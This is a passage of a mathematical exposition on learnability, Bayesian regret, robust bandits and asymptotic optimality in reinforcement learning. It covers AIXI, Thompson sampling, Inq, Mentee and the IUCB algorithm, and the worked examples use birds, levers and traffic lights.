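The next result connects the two ways of measuring regret over a class. *For a countable class and a non-dogmatic prior ζ, a family's Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when its regret goes to zero in every member.*

One direction follows from the one-line bound in the first section,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\mu)\le\frac{\mathrm{BReg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\zeta)}{\zeta(\mu)},$$

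since the left-hand side goes to zero if the right does.

For the other direction, take any ε > 0. The weights add up to 1, so some finite set of environments has total weight at least 1 − ε/2. Regret is at most 1, so the environments outside this set add at most ε/2 to the average. Regret goes to zero in each environment in the set, and the set is finite, so for γ close enough to 1 these environments also add at most ε/2. This is the dominated convergence theorem again, applied to a sum.

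The equivalence holds only in the limit. Suppose the n-th environment has weight $2^{-n}$. If a policy has regret 0.001 in each of the first ten environments, its Bayesian regret is at most about 0.002, whatever it does in the others.

The one-line bound fails if the prior gives a member of the class weight zero. For example, a class of just two schedules, "lever 1 always pays" and "lever 2 always pays", is learnable with at most one mistake. But if the prior puts all its weight on the first schedule, the policy "always pull lever 1" is Bayes-optimal, and its regret in the second environment is 1 at every γ. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this policy, because the prior gives probability zero to a pull of lever 1 that yields nothing, and a Bayes-optimal policy may do anything after an event of probability zero.

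Any prior on an uncountable class gives some members zero weight, because at most n of them can have weight 1/n or more. For example, suppose lever 1 is known to give a reward with probability 0.4, and the prior for lever 2's probability is uniform on [0,1]. A policy pulls lever 2 n times. If the share of rewarded pulls is within $n^{-1/4}$ of 0.7, it switches to lever 1 permanently, and otherwise it stays with whichever lever looks better. Let n grow as γ tends to 1, but more slowly than 1/(1 − γ). For n = 100 million, the window around 0.7 runs from 0.69 to 0.71. The window shrinks to nothing as n grows, so the Bayesian regret goes to zero. But if lever 2's probability is 0.7, the policy almost certainly ends up on lever 1, and its regret tends to 0.3.

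### Bayes-optimal policies as learners

Claim (a) now follows. Let a countable class be learnable, let $\pi_\gamma$ be a family that learns it, and let $\pi^*_\gamma$ be Bayes-optimal for a non-dogmatic prior. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\mu)\le\frac{\mathrm{BReg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\zeta)}{\zeta(\mu)}\le\frac{\mathrm{BReg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\zeta)}{\zeta(\mu)}\longrightarrow0 .$$

The first inequality is the one-line bound. The second holds because no policy has lower Bayesian regret than $\pi^*_\gamma$. The limit follows from the other half of the equivalence, applied to $\pi_\gamma$. This argument assumes learnability, and without it the conclusion can fail, as the Bayes-optimal policy for HeavenHell and its opposite shows.

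For a countable set of schedules, the Bayes-optimal policy is to pick the lever with more posterior weight. The bird sees which lever was right whichever it chooses, so it gains nothing from exploring. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so if the true schedule has prior weight ζ(x), the bird makes at most log₂(1/ζ(x)) mistakes. For a weight of 1/1,024, that is at most ten mistakes, which keeps regret at or below 0.01 when γ = 0.999, though general classes have no such rate.

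*Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves claim (a) for environments by a different route, but its proof has a gap. It assumes that a Bayes-optimal family fails to learn some $\mu_j$, then computes the limit of the Bayesian regret by exchanging the limit with the sum over environments. Dominated convergence permits this only if the regret in every environment has a limit. The regret of a family that fails to learn may have no limit, for instance if it keeps jumping between 0 and ½ as γ tends to 1. The one-line bound closes the gap. At every γ where the regret in $\mu_j$ is at least ε, the Bayesian regret is at least $\zeta(\mu_j)\varepsilon$, whereas the Bayesian regret of a family that learns the class stays below this value for γ close enough to 1. This contradicts Bayes-optimality, so the result is correct. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* has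 the same gap in its version for robust models, and the same repair works.

### The same proofs with nature in them

Matolcsi says all three results also hold for robust models, by "the exact same proof". We can check this by listing what each step of the proof assumes about regret.

| Step | What it assumes | With robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal choice | Regret goes to zero in each member of a finite subset | Unchanged |
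| One-line bound | Regret is never negative | Holds, since the benchmark is the best worst case of any policy |
| Cutting off the prior's tail | Regret is at most 1 | Holds, since worst-case totals also lie in [0,1] |
| Comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy | Both policies come from the same set | Holds if both may randomise, or neither |
| Choosing a Bayes-optimal policy | One exists for every γ | True, but needs its own proof |

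The results in the first three rows hold for any table of numbers between 0 and 1 with a row for each policy and a column for each hypothesis, whatever the environments are. The finite-subset theorem and the equivalence therefore carry over word for word. For claim (d), a proof for a countable class of infra-POMDPs only has to handle finitely many of them at a time, but it still has to show how to learn a finite class when nature can steer the learner's walks.

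Matolcsi assumes that some policy maximises the prior-weighted average of worst-case values, and this can be proved. Some sequence of deterministic policies has averages that approach the highest possible value. With finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many ways to play the first round, so infinitely many policies in the sequence play it the same way. Among those, infinitely many also agree on the second round, and so on. This defines a limit policy, and for every n there are policies arbitrarily far along the sequence that agree with it for n rounds. The later rounds have a total weight of $\gamma^n$, so in any environment the values of two such policies differ by at most $\gamma^n$. The same bound holds for their worst cases and for the weighted averages of those worst cases. Since $\gamma^n$ goes to zero as n grows, the limit policy reaches the highest value.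 For randomised policies the argument is the same, except that the probabilities converge instead of agreeing exactly.

*Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* reaches this conclusion through more general topology, by showing that the worst-case loss is a continuous function on a compact set of policies. Claim (a) doesn't need this conclusion, because its proof also works for a policy whose Bayesian regret is within 1 − γ of the lowest possible, and such a policy always exists.

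Nature makes a difference only in the row about randomising. In an ordinary environment, a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its expected reward is the average of theirs, so the best of them does at least as well. (*Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* calls this set countable, which it isn't, but replacing a sum with an integral fixes the argument.) With nature in the problem, a mixture can have a better worst case than any policy in it.

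The levers with a schedule show this if we treat all schedules as a single hypothesis. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets* allows this because its hypotheses can come from any set of environments, not only from a credal set for each action. As in the rigged casino, a deterministic bird has a worst case of 0, while one that flips coins gets ½ on every schedule. The benchmark is therefore 0 if policies must be deterministic, so every policy has zero regret, but ½ if they may randomise, so every deterministic policy has a regret of ½. That paper's existence result covers deterministic policies, so a reader who applies claim (a) to a family that randomises needs the randomised version of the result.

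The example also shows how a robust model can help. The schedules form an unlearnable class when each is a separate hypothesis, but combining them into one hypothesis makes them trivially learnable, with a guarantee of ½. We can then add sharper hypotheses, such as "lever 1 gives a reward in every even round, and the odd rounds follow any schedule", which guarantees nearly ¾ when γ is near 1. A bird learns both hypotheses if it chooses lever 1 in even rounds until that fails to give a reward, and flips a coin otherwise.

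Combining HeavenHell and its opposite into a single hypothesis also makes them learnable, but the guarantee is again ½, and an agent that achieves it by flipping a coin ends up in hell half the time. The two environments remain unlearnable as separate hypotheses, because every ordinary environment is also a robust model.

### Hypotheses that mention the discount factor

All of these results assume that the hypotheses stay fixed while γ tends to 1. Matolcsi runs into this condition when looking for a robust model in which a hot stove always burns and the average loss from everything else is bounded. The average has to be taken over some period. If that period is fixed, say at 100 rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck makes every such hypothesis false. Averaging over the agent's whole discounted life avoids this, but then the hypothesis depends on γ, so it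 doesn't stay fixed.

Suppose lever 1 always gives half a portion. Lever 3 gives nothing for its first N pulls, and after that either a full portion on every pull or still nothing, depending on the environment. For any fixed N, a sufficiently patient bird can find out which with little regret, so the pair is learnable. Now let N be half of 1/(1 − γ), so that it grows with the bird's patience. Testing lever 3 at once gives a regret of about 0.20 if the lever never gives food, and never testing it gives a regret of about 0.11 if it eventually would. The bird can reduce the larger of these regrets by choosing at random whether to test, or by testing later, but for γ near 1 every policy has a regret of about 0.07 or more in one of the two environments.

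## Universal agents and asymptotic optimality

Every learnability result so far assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true environment, and the bluntest way to make sure of that is to put everything in the class. AIXI, the agent from which the learning-theoretic agenda starts, considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, including random ones. Its prior gives an environment ν the weight

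$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on a fixed reference computer. AIXI plays the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture, written ξ.

If physics is computable, the true environment is in this class, so realizability holds automatically. The prior had also worked well in pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff's predictor uses it to guess the next bit of a sequence, and on any computable sequence it makes at most a constant multiple of K wrong guesses. Changing the reference computer changes this bound by at most a constant. Hutter also proved a precursor of claim (a), that the Bayes-optimal agent for a class succeeds in every environment of the class if some agent does. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because the computable environments include HeavenHell and its opposite. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would meet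 a weaker standard.

### Optimal in the limit

Let $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ be the discounted reward that policy π expects in environment μ from history h onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. The *shortfall* at step t is

$$d_t=V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step t that π has actually produced. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for it, and later work added a third. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class if, in every environment of the class, $d_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* so if the running average $\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}d_t$ goes to zero with probability 1, and *in mean* if the expected value $\mathbb E[d_t]$ goes to zero. The last is close to a PAC guarantee without the number of mistakes: the chance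 that the agent is more than ε from optimal at step t vanishes, at an unknown rate.

None of these optimality notions is a regret bound. An agent that pulls the worst lever for its first million steps can still be strongly asymptotically optimal. As in PAC bounds for environments without resets, the agent is compared with the best policy starting from its current situation, so the loss from having entered a trap is not counted. In HeavenHell and its opposite, every policy has zero shortfall from the second step on.

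Low regret doesn't imply strong optimality, for the same reason that it doesn't imply a PAC bound. An agent that pulls a worse lever on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has low regret, but its per-step shortfall never converges to zero, so it is only weakly optimal.

### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Laurent Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal over all computable environments, and the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

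Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of the effect, restated here with a bird and two levers. Lever 1 always gives half a portion. Lever 2 gives nothing before step i and a full portion from then on, and the bird doesn't know i. Its prior puts weight ½ on "never" and weight 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) on each i = 0, 1, 2, …. With γ = 0.9, testing lever 2 once at step 0 has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing it, so the bird should explore early on. Now suppose it tests lever 2 at step 100 and gets nothing. The weight on "never" rises to 102/103, and any later test has an expected value of at most about 0.455, against 0.5 for staying with lever 1. The bird therefore never tests lever 2 again, and if that lever later turns good, the bird gets half a portion less than it could at every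 step from then on.

This class is learnable, so claim (a) applies to it, and there is no contradiction. A bird that tests lever 2 once, at about step $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, has regret that goes to zero for every fixed i as γ tends to 1. By claim (a), the same holds for Bayes-optimal birds, because more patient ones keep testing for longer. Learnability compares increasingly patient agents from their first step, whereas asymptotic optimality follows one agent with one discount function as time goes to infinity. A reader who sees the claim "Bayesian agents don't learn" should check which of these two limits it refers to.

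### Bad priors

The choice of reference computer is harmless in prediction but can ruin AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a *dogmatic prior* in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy π and a small ε, they define an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives this environment weight ½ and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2.

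As long as the agent follows π, the threatening environment and ξ predict the same observations, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). The agent therefore expects a deviation to yield at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε, and it follows π for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With π = "always pull lever 3" and ε = 0.1, the bird expects at most 0.091 from a deviation. If it has learned to expect about 0.2 a step from lever 3, it will never find out that lever 1 yields 0.8.

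Despite its name, this kind of dogmatic prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is *non-dogmatic* in the sense used in claim (a). Claim (a) remains true because it assumes a learnable class, and the class of computable environments is not learnable.

When ε = 0.1, every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight. For a predictor, that raises the previous section's bound on the number of mistakes by log₂ 20, which is less than five. For an agent the harm can be permanent, since it never collects the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter apply this to AIXI in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a prior built around a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI also gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next step is unaffected, because it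 ignores the threat of future losses. Leike and Hutter also note that the construction fails in Markov decision processes that allow recovery when the horizon grows without limit, because the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly optimal there.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent also depends on the choice of reference computer, which determines the prior. AIXI maximises *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, the average value an agent achieves over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. But for any such prior there is another whose AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum under the first.

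AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, but so is every other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Suppose some policy π′ showed that π is not Pareto optimal. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and 0 forever after any other. π′ does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that randomise.

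### What a deterministic policy cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. So if AIXI fails because it stops exploring, making it explore more can't achieve strong asymptotic optimality while its policy remains deterministic.

Take an environment where the action "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. Call a run of "down" a *long stretch* if it covers at least a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight, which takes 3 steps at γ = 0.9 and 288 at γ = 0.999. The value at the start of a long stretch is at most ⅜ instead of ½, so a strongly optimal policy plays only finitely many of them. Let T be a time after the last one. A second environment is identical up to T, but once the agent completes a long stretch after T, every further "down" pays 1. The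 policy never plays that stretch, so it sees the same rewards in both environments. In the second one it gets ½ when about ¾ is available, so it is not strongly optimal there.

The paper also shows that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that gives reward 1 exactly when the action differs from the policy's choice, and the policy gets no reward there. With discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, even incomputable policies fail to be weakly optimal. A proper test started at step t then has to last until step 2t, and an agent that keeps making such tests loses too much reward on average.

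Under ordinary geometric discounting, a weakly optimal policy exists for deterministic environments. It keeps a list of all of them and acts on the first one that fits the data. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about ln t random actions. The true environment is on the list, so the policy switches environments only finitely often, and the bursts take up a vanishing share of its time. The bursts have to get longer because, if their length were bounded, some environment would give its reward only after a sequence of actions too long for any burst to find.

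### Thompson sampling and recovery from mistakes

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) studies a Thompson sampling agent that draws a new environment from its posterior only after one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover nearly all the discount weight. This agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment.

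The idea of the proof is a chain of comparisons. Let μ be the true environment, ν another one that keeps a substantial posterior weight, and $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\nu$ their optimal policies. Then at late times

$$V_\mu^{\pi_\nu}\approx V_\nu^{\pi_\nu}\ge V_\nu^{\pi_\mu}\approx V_\mu^{\pi_\mu}.$$

The first step holds because the agent keeps drawing ν, and so keeps testing what ν predicts about $\pi_\nu$. If those predictions were wrong, ν would lose its weight. The middle step holds because $\pi_\nu$ is optimal in ν. The last step holds because the weight of μ doesn't go to zero either, so the agent also keeps testing ν's predictions about $\pi_\mu$. Whichever surviving environment the agent draws, it therefore acts nearly as well as if it had drawn the true one. A Bayes-optimal agent has no such reason to keep trying $\pi_\mu$.

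The agent isn't strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw for a whole horizon. In the paper's counterexample, it never stops testing an unpromising path, though it does so less and less often, and the shortfall jumps by a fixed amount each time.

Getting from here to regret takes an extra assumption, *recoverability*. Let the worst possible policy act for the first t − 1 steps and the optimal policy from step t on. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the expected value from step t comes ever closer to what it would have been had the optimal policy acted throughout:

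$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi^*_\mu}[V^*_\mu(h_t)]-\mathbb E_{\mu,\pi}[V^*_\mu(h_t)]\,\Big|\to0 .$$

Any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has undiscounted regret that grows more slowly than the number of time steps T, provided the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets three conditions. The discount weights must stay positive, they must not oscillate, and the horizon they give must grow more slowly than the agent's age.

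Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. For the bird that a noisy lever can scare into an empty tree, the optimal value at γ = 0.9 is 0.8 at the feeder and 0.38 in the tree, whether at step ten or step ten million. Because this gap doesn't shrink, the environment isn't recoverable under geometric discounting. With weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows like √t, so ten steps in the tree matter less and less, and the paper's theorem applies to every weakly communicating finite-state POMDP. Because the theorem covers such a large class, it gives neither a rate nor a constant, while UCRL2's bound gives both in a world like the bird's.

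Strong optimality turned out to be possible for agents that randomise. A deterministic policy either stops making long tests or keeps suffering the drop in value that each one causes. A random policy can decide afresh at each step. If it explores with probability 1/ln t at step t, its value at any given moment is hardly affected, yet it completes runs of exploration of every length infinitely often, because $\sum_t(\ln t)^{-m}$ is infinite for every m. (With probability 1/t it would complete only finitely many runs of two.)

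*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, for any discount function with a bounded horizon. At each step Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and joins one with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. Leike and Hutter's table of optimality notions lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but this is now known to hold only for deterministic policies. The sources also have an unresolved discrepancy about Thompson sampling. The 2016 paper leaves open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, while Cohen, Catt and Hutter cite that paper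 as the proof that it is.

### Curiosity and the cat

An agent that explores enough to satisfy these definitions will also try anything that might kill it. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues makes this argument, and treats the asymptotic optimality that Inq achieves as a reason to object to such agents.

If an agent is strongly optimal over all computable environments, and the true environment satisfies a *No Heaven* assumption, meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is *accessible* if some computable course of action, started from a recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring, brings it about within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in the paper's word,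 "incapacitated".

The proof resembles the one about long stretches. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions only finitely often, say seven times. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which the eighth try leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment must therefore try an eighth time, and the same argument then applies to the ninth. So it tries every computable sequence, from every recurring situation, infinitely often. If one of these sequences is fatal with probability 0.01 each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. A version for weakly optimal agents concerns opportunities that recur with positive frequency. Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

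The word "incapacitated" suggests more harm than the definition requires. If someone boards up the window that the bird might fly into, the bird can no longer die that way, so it counts as incapacitated with respect to that death even though nothing bad has happened to it. The paper argues that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing all ability to reach a destruction state means an enormous loss of ability in general, which seems fair for a robot in a city and less so for a chess program. Like asymptotic optimality itself, the theorem gives no rate, so the agent could have a very long and high-reward life before it is destroyed or incapacitated.

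The objection still has force, because asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement. Agents with sublinear regret in recoverable environments were already known to fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize an agent for falling into any trap, yet requiring it is enough to make the agent fall into them.

Each way of avoiding this problem has a drawback. AIXI avoids it by ceasing to explore, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable given their result. Restricting the class of environments also helps, because the proof needs every environment where one more try leads to heaven. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves its guarantee for any finite or compact class, and a finite class contains only finitely many optimistic hypotheses to rule out. But the agent then needs good grounds for excluding all other environments.

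The paper proposes an agent, Mentee, that explores by handing control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If its horizon is bounded and its classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the probability of deferring goes to zero and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The paper simulated this on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a penalty of 30 per step forever. The mentor avoided traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor, Thompson sampling, and the information-seeking agents Inq and BayesExp, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but its own choices may still be fatal if it generalises badly. The paper also cites earlier work by Kosoy on finite Markov decision processes,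 where the agent has finite regret if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. This guarantee is much stronger, but it covers a much smaller class of environments.

### Agents that have to predict each other

AIXI's hypothesis class contains all computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so a world with two AIXIs is outside both agents' classes. This is a form of the grain of truth problem from the first section that more computing power won't fix.

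*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this problem. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. A program could therefore query the oracle about itself and do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. To prevent this contradiction, the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If the program asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above ½, the oracle can answer yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. Leike's thesis uses reflective oracles to construct a class that contains the Bayes-optimal policies of the agents that reason over it. In any unknown computable environment with several agents, agents based on Thompson sampling over that class converge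 to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain much by switching strategy.

Three recent papers extend this work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies in which every player gives positive weight to the others' Bayes-optimal strategies. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats agents that predict their own actions along with the world, and introduces a variant of the oracles, the reflective universal inductor, alongside them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) returns to prediction and applies the oracles there.

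These constructions answer one of the infra-Bayesian programme's two objections to realizability by showing that idealised agents can have true hypotheses about one another. However, the agents all rely on an oracle that no program can implement. A program can only approximate it in the limit, with no way to know when the approximation is good enough. The constructions don't answer Appel and Kosoy's other objection, that the world takes more computation than any agent inside it can perform.

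## Bandits whose arms carry sets of probabilities

Robust bandits are the simplest setting that uses hypotheses which can be true without describing the whole environment. Suppose a bird can pull lever A, which gives seeds with a probability that nature picks from [0.4, 0.9] in each round, or lever B, which always gives them with probability 0.5. The worst-case probabilities are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the maximin value is 0.5, and a bird that knows the model stays on B.

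Now let nature set lever A's probability to 0.9 for 1,000 rounds and to 0.4 for the next 4,000. A bird that stays on A collects 900 + 1,600 = 2,500 seeds on average, which is exactly the benchmark of 5,000 × 0.5. Its shortfall is zero, although it would have collected 2,900 by moving to B after round 1,000. (The policy "always pull A" still has a robust regret of 500, because robust regret takes the worst case and nature could have chosen 0.4 from the start.)

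A learner that always pulls the lever with the better average would also stay on A, since it takes 4,000 bad rounds for A's average to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Nature can mislead such a learner only by giving it good rounds first. Those rounds yield 400 seeds more than the benchmark, and the learner loses that surplus over the bad rounds.

### Two more proofs of the finite-arm claim

The finite-arm part of claim (b) follows from the one-sided argument for UCB, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{KT\ln T}+K+1$. Matolcsi's proof in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the learner just described, with some exploration added. Suppose the learner cycles through the arms in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average so far. Let arm 1 have the highest worst case, $V_M$, and suppose that arm 1's average never falls below $V_M-\varepsilon$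 from round $t_0$ on.

In any later round without exploration, the arm that the learner pulls has an average of at least $V_M-\varepsilon$ too, or the learner would have preferred arm 1. Look at the last such pull of each arm. All its earlier pulls together earned at least $V_M-\varepsilon$ on average. This leaves out at most the first $t_0$ rounds, the √T rounds of exploration and one last pull per arm, so the shortfall is at most

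$$\varepsilon T+t_0+\sqrt T+K.$$

Dividing by T and letting T grow leaves ε, which can be as small as we like.

The proof needs arm 1's average to settle at or above $V_M$. The ordinary law of large numbers can't supply this, because it assumes independent draws from one distribution, and nature can change arm 1's distribution in response to everything the learner has done. As in the UCB argument, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality takes its place, because it needs only a conditional mean of at least $V_M$ on every pull. The probability that the average is below $V_M-\varepsilon$ after some number of pulls $s\ge s_0$ is then at most

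$$\sum_{s\ge s_0}e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}=\frac{e^{-2s_0\varepsilon^2}}{1-e^{-2\varepsilon^2}}.$$

For ε = 0.1 this is below 0.01 once $s_0$ reaches 427.

Nature may use a different strategy for every discount factor, so the same $t_0$ has to work against all of them. A limit theorem for martingales wouldn't guarantee this on its own, but the inequality does, because its right-hand side doesn't depend on what nature does. Matolcsi writes out the proof only for countable classes, but the learner doesn't use the class, so this version covers all robust bandits with K arms at once. The learner is slow, though. With two arms, it may not make its 427th exploratory pull of the better one until round 854², or about 729,000, by which time UCB's regret bound is below 0.01 per round.

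The other proof is a reduction to Exp3, which Kosoy and Pathak mention in one line. It works even though nature picks a distribution after it sees the arm, while the adversary in the rigged casino sets the rewards of all arms beforehand. A strategy of nature assigns a distribution to every history and every arm, so we can draw a reward for each arm in advance and show the learner only the reward of the arm it pulls. The learner then sees exactly what it would have seen in the robust bandit. Kosoy notes that the best arm in hindsight isn't defined in robust bandits, because nature chooses only the outcomes that occur. The advance draws supply the missing outcomes.

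With these rewards, arm 1 has a conditional mean of at least $V_M$ after every history, so the best fixed arm has an expected total reward of at least $TV_M$. Exp3's expected total reward is therefore at least $TV_M-\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, the same guarantee as in a zero-sum game.

This is also why an adversary that reacts does no harm here. Low regret was worthless in the example where stepping on lever 1 made every lever stop giving seeds, because the best fixed lever then looked as bad as the bird's own choices. In a robust bandit, nature can't push arm 1 below $V_M$, whatever the bird has done. For levers A and B over 5,000 rounds, Exp3 collects at least 2,382 seeds on average. The guarantee is empty for levers that can stop for ever, because a robust bandit that describes them must allow every lever a probability of zero, which makes $V_M$ zero.

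### Equations for the mean outcome

Both proofs need a finite K. Adversarial bandit theory can handle infinitely many arms, but only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, for example linearly. Kosoy, in the 2025 journal version of the thesis, gives an example where it doesn't. Residents of a city drive to the beach or to the cinema, and on each route they cross a third road at a set of traffic lights. An arm is a choice of light durations. The outcome is the number of trips on each of the three roads, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is minus the total waiting time. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with

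$$\mathbb E[y_{\text{third}}]=\theta_1,\qquad \mathbb E[y_{\text{beach}}+y_{\text{cinema}}]=\theta_2 .$$

The split of residents between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, and it can change abruptly when a duration crosses some threshold. The hypothesis does not specify the split.

Suppose both sets of lights run on a 60-second cycle, with $\theta_1=0.4$ and $\theta_2=0.8$. A driver meets a red light of b seconds with probability b/60 and then waits b/2 seconds on average. Nature's worst choice sends all residents to whichever junction has the longer red light. The best arm therefore gives them the same red light at both junctions, and 30 seconds minimises the worst case, for a total wait of 12 seconds. If everyone actually goes to the beach, the city could cut the wait to about 8 seconds by giving the third road nearly all the green time at the cinema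 junction, but robust regret does not count this 4-second difference.

Each hypothesis in a *linear robust bandit* is a set of affine equations whose coefficients may depend on the arm x. The credal set of x contains every distribution whose mean outcome satisfies the equations for x, and K(x) is the set of those means. If the reward is linear in the outcome, the worst-case expected reward of x is the lowest reward on K(x). Kosoy also allows rewards that are convex in the outcome.

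This framework requires the learner to see more than its reward. If the reward is the whole outcome, an equation for its mean either fixes the mean completely or leaves it completely open. To allow anything in between we would need an inequality, and inequalities can make learning hopeless. Let the arms be vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, let rewards lie in [−1, 1], and let each hypothesis be a vector θ of length 1 with

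$$\mathbb E[r]\ge\langle\theta,x\rangle .$$

The maximin value is 1, which the arm x = θ achieves. Suppose nature gives a reward of exactly ½ on every arm with ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ ½. The learner then sees only ½ until it pulls an arm with ⟨θ, x⟩ > ½. If θ is random, a given arm meets this condition with probability at most $e^{-d/8}$, which is about 3.7 in a million for d = 100. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner therefore has at least a 62% chance of never pulling such an arm, in which case its regret is 50,000.

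Let the learner also see a second outcome s between 0 and 1, with

$$\mathbb E[s]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[r]-\langle\theta,x\rangle\big).$$

Since s can't be negative, this puts the same lower limit on the reward as before. But now r − 2s has mean ⟨θ, x⟩ on every pull, whatever nature does, so the learner gets the same kind of feedback as in an ordinary linear bandit.

Kosoy partly avoids the requirement by showing that the reward alone can serve as a richer outcome if the hypothesis concerns several of its moments. For example, the equation $\mathbb E[r^2]=0.25$ allows any mean reward from −½ to ½.

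### The IUCB algorithm

IUCB ("imprecise UCB") keeps a confidence set of hypotheses, each a vector θ in m dimensions, and applies optimism to their maximin values. For an arm x and an average outcome $\bar y$, let $Z(x,\bar y)$ be the set of vectors whose equations for x the average $\bar y$ satisfies exactly. The algorithm repeats a cycle:

1. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value.
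2. Pull that hypothesis's best arm over and over, and update the average outcome $\bar y$ after each of the n pulls so far. Stop when some hypothesis in the confidence set is at a distance of at least $2(m+1)\eta/\sqrt n$ from $Z(x,\bar y)$, where η is a constant that the user sets.
3. Discard every hypothesis farther than $\eta/\sqrt n$ from $Z(x,\bar y)$.

The true hypothesis survives with high probability. Nature may choose a different mean outcome in every round, but each mean satisfies the true equations for x, and so does their average, because the equations are linear. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, $\bar y$ is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of that average with high probability.

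If $\bar y$ nearly satisfies the equations of the optimistic hypothesis during a cycle, the average reward is at least about what that hypothesis guarantees, which is no less than the true maximin value. Otherwise, the stopping condition soon holds and the cycle ends. Each completed cycle makes the confidence set 2(m+1) times narrower in some direction and shrinks its volume by a constant factor. After about m² cycles, up to logarithmic factors, the set is so thin that the remaining regret is small.

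In the traffic example, the first optimistic hypothesis is that there is no traffic. The city rules this out after counting cars for a few days, and its estimates of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ improve from then on. It never estimates how residents divide between the beach and the cinema.

Kosoy proves that for k equations the expected regret over T rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,m^2k^{5/6}\sqrt T,$$

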